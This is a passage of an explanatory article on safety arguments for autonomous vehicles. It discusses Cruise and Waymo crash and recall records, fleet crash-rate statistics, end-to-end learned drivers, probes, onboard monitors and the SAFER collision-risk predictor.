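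The dragging is easier to classify, because the car's model was wrong about both the pedestrian and the road. Just before the impact, the car's lidar could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane, so the software recorded a collision with the side of the car instead of the front. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal collision, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it kept driving to look for the outermost lane and reached 7.7 miles per hour.

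The changing classifications that mattered so much in Tempe made no difference here, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a motor vehicle as a person.

The rule for choosing an action also relied too heavily on the world model. The car had hit a woman and then lost track of her, although a side camera showed her legs the whole time. As described earlier, Jha and colleagues would have the model include a possible vehicle behind a truck that blocks the view. By the same reasoning, the model should have included a possible person under the car, so that moving would have counted as unsafe. The car finally stopped because a check on its wheels found that one had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

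Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car behaved as its designers had specified, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from such behavior.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator in these records, has described several failures in recall filings with the road safety agency NHTSA. The filings are a few pages long and give much less detail than the two crash investigations.

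In May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four things were true:

1. The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. Perception had given the pole a low "damage score."
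3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The car had evidently detected the pole, so a detection benchmark could have counted this as a success. The model was wrong about a property of the pole, apparently how much damage hitting it would do. The filing doesn't define the score or explain why it was low. A blog post, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), asks how the low score could have got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It suggests the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and the error mattered only because the car pulled over. If so, this perception error shows up only under certain plans.

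In December 2023, a Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed facing backward. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the risk as a wrong prediction of another vehicle's motion. That error is in the world model or the planner, depending on which one handles prediction.

The school-bus recall shows how a change to prediction can expose a bad rule in the planner. US drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for such buses, but their software sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way, and they drove on to clear a path for it. Waymo had designed the cars to get out of the way of buses, and for a long time this caused no known problem at school stops. The cars began to make the mistake after a software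 release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions.

The car wrongly inferred that it was blocking the school bus, which was a prediction error. The planner's rule was also unsafe, because even a car that really was blocking a school bus should have stayed where it was. Waymo changed the rule so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. Testing the new prediction software alone might not have revealed the problem, since predictions that were better on average could still trigger the bad rule more often.

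The fix did not end the violations. In November 2025, a NHTSA official asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). By January the district had counted 23, some of them after the recall, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation (Education Week, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix was adequate in 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA has not yet established whether the fix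 was incomplete or the cars were also passing buses for some other reason.

The clearest example of an unsafe action given a correct model comes from April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain by keeping cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This prevents the dangerous situation without correcting the planner, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

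Sometimes the official record doesn't show which claim failed. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." The first would be a planning error and the second a world-model error, and Waymo's update addressed both.

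In November, Waymo issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, and one over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. California had banned robotaxis from freeways days earlier, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. A car that stops for a police officer's signal but then drives off may have lost track of the officer or misjudged when the signal ended, and the two errors need different fixes.

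### How much driving Waymo has done

A developer with a large fleet can compare how often its cars crash with how often human drivers do, instead of arguing about the model and the actions separately. The first section explained why this was impractical for a test fleet of 100 cars, but Waymo's fleet is now much larger.

According to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was then adding about two million a week. At that pace, the total would have reached roughly 240 million by the start of December 2026. The actual total is probably higher, since the fleet has grown from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to almost 4,500.

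The table shows what 240 million miles could establish. It uses Kalra and Paddock's national rates for human drivers and assumes the robotaxis are ten times safer, so the counts in the middle column are hypothetical. The last column gives the 95% range that each count would support.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Expected robotaxi count | What that count would show |
|---|---|---|---|
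| Reported crashes | 456 | 46 | 7 to 14 times safer |
| Reported injuries | 185 | 18 | 6 to 17 times safer |
| Deaths | 2.6 | 0 | At worst, 1.4 times as dangerous |

A record of this length can therefore show a large improvement in crashes and injuries, but not in deaths. With twice the mileage and no deaths, Waymo could show that its death rate was below the national human rate, though not by how much. A single death would widen the uncertainty again. Serious injuries fall between the last two rows, and whether the record can show a large improvement in them depends on how the comparison defines "serious."

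### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo's December 2025 claim to have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. Waymo has an interest in this figure, and the ratio doesn't show how many crashes it is based on. If human drivers would have had 60 such crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 5, the ratio would be twelve, but with so few crashes its 95% confidence interval would run from 5 to 37, even if the human figure were exact.

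The human figure is inexact because it depends on which drivers the analyst chooses. National averages include rural highways, where crashes are rarer but more often fatal, while Waymo has operated mainly in cities. A fair comparison would use human drivers on the same kinds of streets, at the same times of day, and count the same kinds of crashes. Minor crashes are the hardest to match because many human drivers never report them, while Waymo's record with NHTSA includes 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. Those collisions led to the recall of 1,212 vehicles described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025).

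The count also doesn't record why a crash happened. In January 2026, NHTSA opened *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), an investigation into a crash with one injury. A fleet comparison counts this crash the same way whether the car failed to detect the child or had no room to stop. This makes the count harder to manipulate than a claim about blame, and it measures what a pedestrian would care about, but it doesn't show an engineer what to fix.

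NHTSA's investigations are a different kind of outside check because they start from a particular behavior, which could continue even while the overall injury rate is very low. After a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus as students were getting off, the agency inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Even a well-supported factor of twelve might not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, as calling a ratio of ten to one "nowhere near good enough." They also point to the Cruise crash, after which the company lost its license to operate in San Francisco, although they think its poor initial response probably contributed to that loss.

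### New software and new cities

Waymo changed its software many times over the 240 million miles, so the total reveals little about any single release. For example, Waymo's cars had the software with the school-bus defect from about mid-September to mid-November 2025. At two million miles a week, they drove about 16 million miles in that time. They received 12 citations linked to the defect but had no related collisions, so an injury count would not have revealed it.

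Even a defect that injured people could go unnoticed for a while. Over 16 million miles, human drivers would cause about 12 reported injuries, and a fleet ten times safer would have about one. If a new release doubled the fleet's injury rate, the expected number would rise from about one to about two, an increase that chance alone could easily produce.

Miles driven with older software are still relevant if the new software is similar. The developer must still argue that the change couldn't have made the car much more dangerous, which requires knowing what each part of the system does. For a new lidar detector, the developer can rerun the perception tests and check that its errors stay within the planner's limits. The school-bus case shows that the developer must also test the changed part together with the planner.

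A fleet's overall injury rate can also hide problems in new places. Suppose a new city supplies 5% of a fleet's miles and has three times the injury rate of its other cities. The overall rate rises by only 10%. The same applies to new types of road. Millions of miles on city streets gave Waymo little evidence about how its cars would respond to a closed freeway ramp, and in April 2026 six of its cars drove past closure signs in Phoenix into construction zones. The developer should therefore report crashes separately for each city and type of road, although each record will cover fewer miles and so give a less certain rate.

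### What a fleet record can replace

The two-part argument gives an upper limit on the crash rate, while a fleet record measures the rate directly. The record includes crashes caused by worn brakes, bad maps and things nobody thought of, so it is the best available check on the assumptions outside the two claims. If the upper limit is one injury in 100 million miles and the fleet has had ten over that distance, at least one of the numbers in the argument is wrong.

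A long enough record can replace much of the calculation for injuries and minor crashes on roads the fleet already drives. A regulator deciding whether to let the current cars continue in Phoenix doesn't need a precise probability for each perception error if the measured injury rate there is low. The developer still needs both claims to decide what to fix, as the recalls show, and to argue for deploying the first cars in a new city or with new software.

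A good record also predicts less than it seems to. As described earlier, a failure-free period gives only even odds of another equally long one, unless there is already good reason to trust the system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this exception may not apply to systems that use machine learning. If Waymo's weekly mileage has grown in proportion to its fleet, its cars now drive about six million miles a week and will cover another 240 million in roughly nine months.

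By the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had driven the 11-mile test loop about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Across all of Uber's test sites, the NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months. In 33 of them, another vehicle had hit the Uber car, and in two more a passerby had vandalized it. In the other two, the Uber car had hit a bent post and a parked car. Uber's cars had never hit a pedestrian, and the counts did not reveal that the software discarded a person's earlier positions each time it reclassified that person.

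## Learned drivers without a separate, readable model

Investigators could explain the Uber crash because the car's software had recorded how it classified the pedestrian and where it predicted she would go. An end-to-end driver may not produce such a record. It is a learned system that maps sensor data to driving commands, or to a trajectory (the car's planned positions over the next few seconds), without needing a world model that people can inspect. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the developer can't easily tell whether it missed her or detected her and responded badly.

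### What happens to the two claims

A conventional car chooses its action in two steps:

> M = h(x), then a = π(M)

An end-to-end driver computes its action directly from the sensor data. A developer could split its network at some layer and call the first part perception and the second part the planner. But the world model would then be the thousands of unlabeled numbers passed between them, and nobody could check whether an action was safe given those numbers.

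Without a readable world model M, the only claim left is that the car's actions are safe in the real world. The developer has to support it mainly with driving and simulation, which again requires the enormous mileages that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Recorded drives are also less useful, because the traffic in them doesn't react to an end-to-end driver, just as it doesn't react to a planner. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy (2025), warned that a network can do very well on recordings without driving well on the road. Retraining the network can change how it interprets a scene and how it responds at the same time, so no earlier test result automatically carries over.

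### Why developers give up the interface

Tesla used to build separate modules because they were easier to debug. Elluswamy gives two main reasons for abandoning them. One is that engineers can't write down everything people want from a driver, such as when to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a deep puddle. The other is that the interface between perception and planning loses information.

Suppose perception is 30% sure that a shape at the roadside is a pedestrian, but reports only objects it is at least 50% sure of. The planner then gets no report of the shape and keeps the car's speed unchanged. If the planner had received the 30% estimate, it could have slowed the car slightly. A modular system can pass on probabilities too, but Tesla executive Elluswamy says in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) that this doesn't work very well in practice.

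Modules can also magnify each other's errors. If a detector misplaces a parked car by 30 centimeters for one frame, a tracker that treats this position and the previous one as accurate will calculate that the car moved sideways at 3 m/s. The planner may then brake for a lane change that isn't happening.

Even Waymo accepts part of this argument. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as saying that nobody can list variables sufficient for good driving. A hand-designed record of a pedestrian might contain her position, speed and type. A learned record might also include the position of her head and arms, which could help predict whether she will step into the road.

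End-to-end training also teaches the network which errors matter. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, the training signal runs from the car's controls back to the sensor inputs. An object detector trained separately doesn't get this signal, so its training may penalize missing a harmless parked car as much as missing one in the vehicle's path. Corso and colleagues added a risk penalty to correct this. End-to-end training does something similar automatically, at least for errors whose consequences appear in the training data.

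Tesla's best example is a highway video in which the car ahead spins out of control. That car is moving away from the Tesla's path, but the Tesla is already braking at about 4 m/s² before the other car hits a barrier and bounces back. A world model with only positions and velocities would have shown the spinning car leaving the lane. But one chosen video doesn't show how often the network responds this well.

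Elluswamy also says that over more than 10 billion miles, driving with Tesla's software was twice as safe as driving manually. A human supervised nearly all of those miles, so the figure measures the car and the human together, and a claim about driving with nobody at the wheel needs separate evidence.

### How current designs differ

Tesla and Wayve are closest to using a single network. Elluswamy estimates that Tesla's network has to reduce about two billion pieces of input, from 30 seconds of video and other data, to two outputs, the next steering and acceleration commands. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that his company replaces the conventional modules with one network. But Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system," and could find no details of how it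 works.

Waymo trains its network end to end but keeps separate parts within it. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company describes three:

- A sensor encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned vectors.
- A vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane.
- A decoder uses the results to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory.

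The objects and road layout are readable, so engineers can test them against ground truth. But the learned vectors also pass between the parts, and they carry information that the object list lacks. Something in the vectors could cause the decoder to output a bad trajectory even if every object on the list was correct.

NVIDIA runs two complete systems side by side. An end-to-end system does the main driving, and a conventional one adds safety limits. Mobileye keeps its components separate, so the original two-part argument applies directly to its design.

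### Reading a model out of the network

To recover a world model from an end-to-end driver, a developer can train a small extra network, called a probe, to decode the driver's internal activity. The developer runs the driver on labeled recordings and trains the probe to predict, for example, the distance to the nearest pedestrian from the activity in one layer. If the probe is accurate on new recordings, that layer contains information about the distance.

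The car may not use the information that a probe decodes. A probe attached to the raw camera pixels would be an ordinary object detector, and it could find pedestrians that the driving network ignores. To test whether the car acts on what the probe decodes, an engineer could alter the network's internal activity so that the probe detects a pedestrian 20 meters ahead, change as little else as possible, and see whether the car brakes.

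*SAFER*, which studies a planner that learns from staged failures in simulation, shows the difference between information a planner contains and information it uses. The planner predicts the next 1.6 seconds for each possible plan as a series of unlabeled numbers. The researchers trained one small network to decode traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians from these numbers. When a light was about to change, the decoded prediction was right in 77% of cases, compared with 3% for repeating the current reading. For changes involving pedestrians near the car's path, the figures were 57% and 51%.

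The study concludes that the predictions contain the information that driving decisions depend on. But the planner never uses this decoder, and the researchers tested the decoder on an early version of the model, before the further training that produced the version that drives. So the result doesn't show what information the planner acted on.

The planner does use the output of a second small network, the risk predictor, which estimates the probability of a collision. The planner lowers each plan's score in proportion to that probability. Removing this penalty raised collisions with pedestrians from 12.7 to 20.6 per 100 kilometers in the simulator's dense traffic. This is direct evidence that the output affects the car's actions, although a collision probability is much less informative than a list of objects.

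### Extra outputs from the driving network

Tesla trains its driving network to produce readable outputs as well as commands. These outputs include nearby vehicles, traffic lights, road boundaries, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and explanations in ordinary language. In 2025, Elluswamy said only the control actions matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary. In 2026, he compared the extra outputs to "reasoning traces," which engineers can use to diagnose bad decisions, and presented them as a way to give guarantees about rare situations.

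Training all the outputs together makes them more likely to rely on the same features of the scene. But the decoded scene could still correctly show cones blocking the road while the steering output sends the car between them. For a guarantee, the developer would need to show that such mismatches are rare and that the steering changes when the decoded scene does.

A monitor can use the decoded model even if the driving network doesn't. The original argument requires only that the chosen action is safe in M and that M is safely approximate, however the car chose the action. If a monitor checks every trajectory against the decoded objects, the developer has to show that those objects are accurate enough, but not that they influenced the steering. That influence matters if there is no monitor, because a correct list of objects doesn't by itself make the next action safe. It also matters when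 engineers use the list to explain a crash.

Checking the trajectory against a decoded list that the driver didn't use has an advantage. A planner that searches a world model for the best plan tends to find false gaps in traffic, as described earlier. An end-to-end driver doesn't search the list, so it doesn't favor trajectories that exploit the list's errors. However, the list and the trajectory come from the same early layers. If those layers fail to detect a pedestrian in low sun, the list will omit her, the car will keep going and the monitor will approve the trajectory.

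### Checking against a separate model

If the monitor has its own world model, the end-to-end driver only proposes trajectories, and the two claims apply to the monitor's model and rules. NVIDIA's conventional system, which it describes as a safety-certified perception and planning stack, comes close to this arrangement. The monitor still has the problems described earlier, such as false alarms and hazards it can't detect.

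Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that an "independent onboard validation layer" checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This layer also uses AI, so by Bloomfield and Rushby's definition the car is unassuredly guarded. The layer's independence also depends on where it gets its world model. In 2025, Waymo said that the readable objects from its main network support this safety check, and that the decoder supplies signals for it. If the layer uses only those objects, it can't detect a pedestrian that the sensor encoder missed.

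A strict monitor can also remove some of the benefits of learning. In Tesla's puddle example, a rule against crossing into the oncoming lane would force the car through the water. More flexible rules require the monitor's own model to include more. To allow the maneuver when the lane is empty, for example, the monitor would need to detect oncoming traffic far enough ahead.

Waymo considers the extra layer essential. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale of operation. This is relevant evidence because Waymo has tried such systems, but the company hasn't published the comparison. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo recommends also favor a company with its long head start.

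### World models that predict the future

Developers also use "world model" to mean a learned system that predicts what might happen next, given past scenes and a proposed action. The world model in the two-part argument describes the street as it is now, so it can be accurate even when the prediction is bad.

Many predictive models run outside the car, as simulators. Tesla's simulator generates video for all eight of the car's cameras and responds to steering and braking. Engineers use it to replay old failures with new software, for example to check whether the car now leaves more room for a pedestrian it once passed too closely. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) introduced in February, generates camera and lidar data. Unlike a recording, such a simulator reacts to what the car does, but its results count as evidence only if it is realistic.

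The simulator may also have the same gaps as the driver. Tesla can train both on the same data, and Waymo builds its driver, its simulator and the AI critic that grades the driving from the same underlying model. If the training data contains no overturned trailers, the driver may not recognize one, the simulator may never generate one, and the critic may not detect the mistake. This shared origin weakens Waymo's assurance that the critic keeps the driver from "grading its own homework."

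### How SAFER tested its risk predictor

*SAFER* instead uses its predictive model inside the planner. The planner receives a map of the nearby street directly from the simulator, so its description of the present is essentially exact. The study is therefore a useful test of prediction without perception errors.

The researchers took 450 collisions from the training data, 150 each with vehicles, pedestrians and everything else, and 150 control segments without a collision. For each one, they gave the model the preceding 1.6 seconds and the actions the driver actually took next, at every tenth of a second over the last three seconds before impact. A predicted collision probability above 50% counted as a warning. They later ran the same test on collisions that the finished system caused while it was driving.

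| | Recorded collisions | The system's own collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 450 | 68 |
| Collisions with a warning | 95–97%, from one second before impact | 4% of those with vehicles, 5% of those with pedestrians |
| Control segments | 150 | 300 |
| False alarms | None | None |
| Highest probability in a control segment | 29% | Below 4% |

The left column shows that the predictor learned to recognize the collisions in its training data, but it was worse at timing them. Half a second to a second before impact, it placed only 54% to 57% of them at or before the moment they happened. It raised no false alarms, but the test covered only 150 segments of three seconds each. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 2% of segments, or one false alarm every two and a half minutes.

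The right column matters more for a safety case, because there the predictor warned before only about three of the 67 collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. This is probably partly because the planner had already rejected the plans that the predictor rated as dangerous. The remaining collisions came mostly from plans that the predictor wrongly rated as safe. The finished system also used a retrained predictor, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting plans rated as dangerous.

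*SAFER* includes a short proof of why choosing the best-scoring plan favors errors of this kind. Let J(a) be the model's score for plan a, and J\*(a) its true score. The planner chooses â, the plan with the highest J, while a\* is the plan that is really best. Suppose the model's score for each plan is right on average. The planner chose â, so J(â) is at least J(a\*), and J(a\*) equals J\*(a\*) on average. It follows that

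> E[J(â) − J\*(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0

where E means the average. The model therefore overrates the chosen plan by at least as much as that plan falls short of the best one. For example, if two plans are equally good and the model's score for each is independently 1 point too high or too low, with equal probability, the chosen plan's score will be too high in three cases out of four.

In most comparisons, the predictor still assigned higher probabilities to the system's own collisions than to the control segments, so a much lower warning threshold might catch more of those collisions. A developer would have to choose that threshold using one set of the system's own collisions and test it on another.

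### Assuring the component or the system

Tesla relies mainly on the learned driver for safety. Elluswamy argues that one large network, trained on enough rare situations, avoids fixes that cause new faults, and that thorough evaluation can catch the faults that remain. The safety case then depends mostly on that evaluation, which Elluswamy calls the hardest problem in self-driving.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and say that developers tend to rely on the first as AI makes up more of a system. They think this rarely provides credible assurance, because nobody knows exactly how the learned component works. They would instead treat the component as an untrusted black box and base the assurance on the system around it, with external checks, diverse components and a safe response to failure.

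Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a car's external check may itself need AI, because perception is difficult without it. The developer would then have to assure that learned component. Its task may be simpler than driving, since it only has to find obstacles, but the developer would still need the kind of evidence that Tesla is trying to collect. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby saw merit in both approaches and potential value in combining them.

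Better prediction may not be enough for a safety case either. In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, a post from the University of York, Zou (2026) argues that predicting what will happen is different from assuring safety. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety case must also establish how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a trip, and when the car has to slow down or stop. That requires a causal model with explicit assumptions, uncertainties and operating limits, which most learned world models don't provide. Zou proposes structural causal world models for this purpose but doesn't test them in the post.

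*SAFER* faced a problem of this kind. Drivers brake hard in danger, so hard braking and collisions often occur together in recorded data. A predictor trained only on this data could learn that braking raises the risk. The researchers therefore penalized it in training whenever it gave a higher collision probability to the same maneuver with more braking. The penalty assumes that braking harder doesn't cause collisions, which is usually right, but not when another car is close behind. In their second simulator, the other cars follow recorded paths and don't react, so slowing down could cause a rear-end collision. The researchers therefore left the penalty out when the system continued learning from its own driving there.
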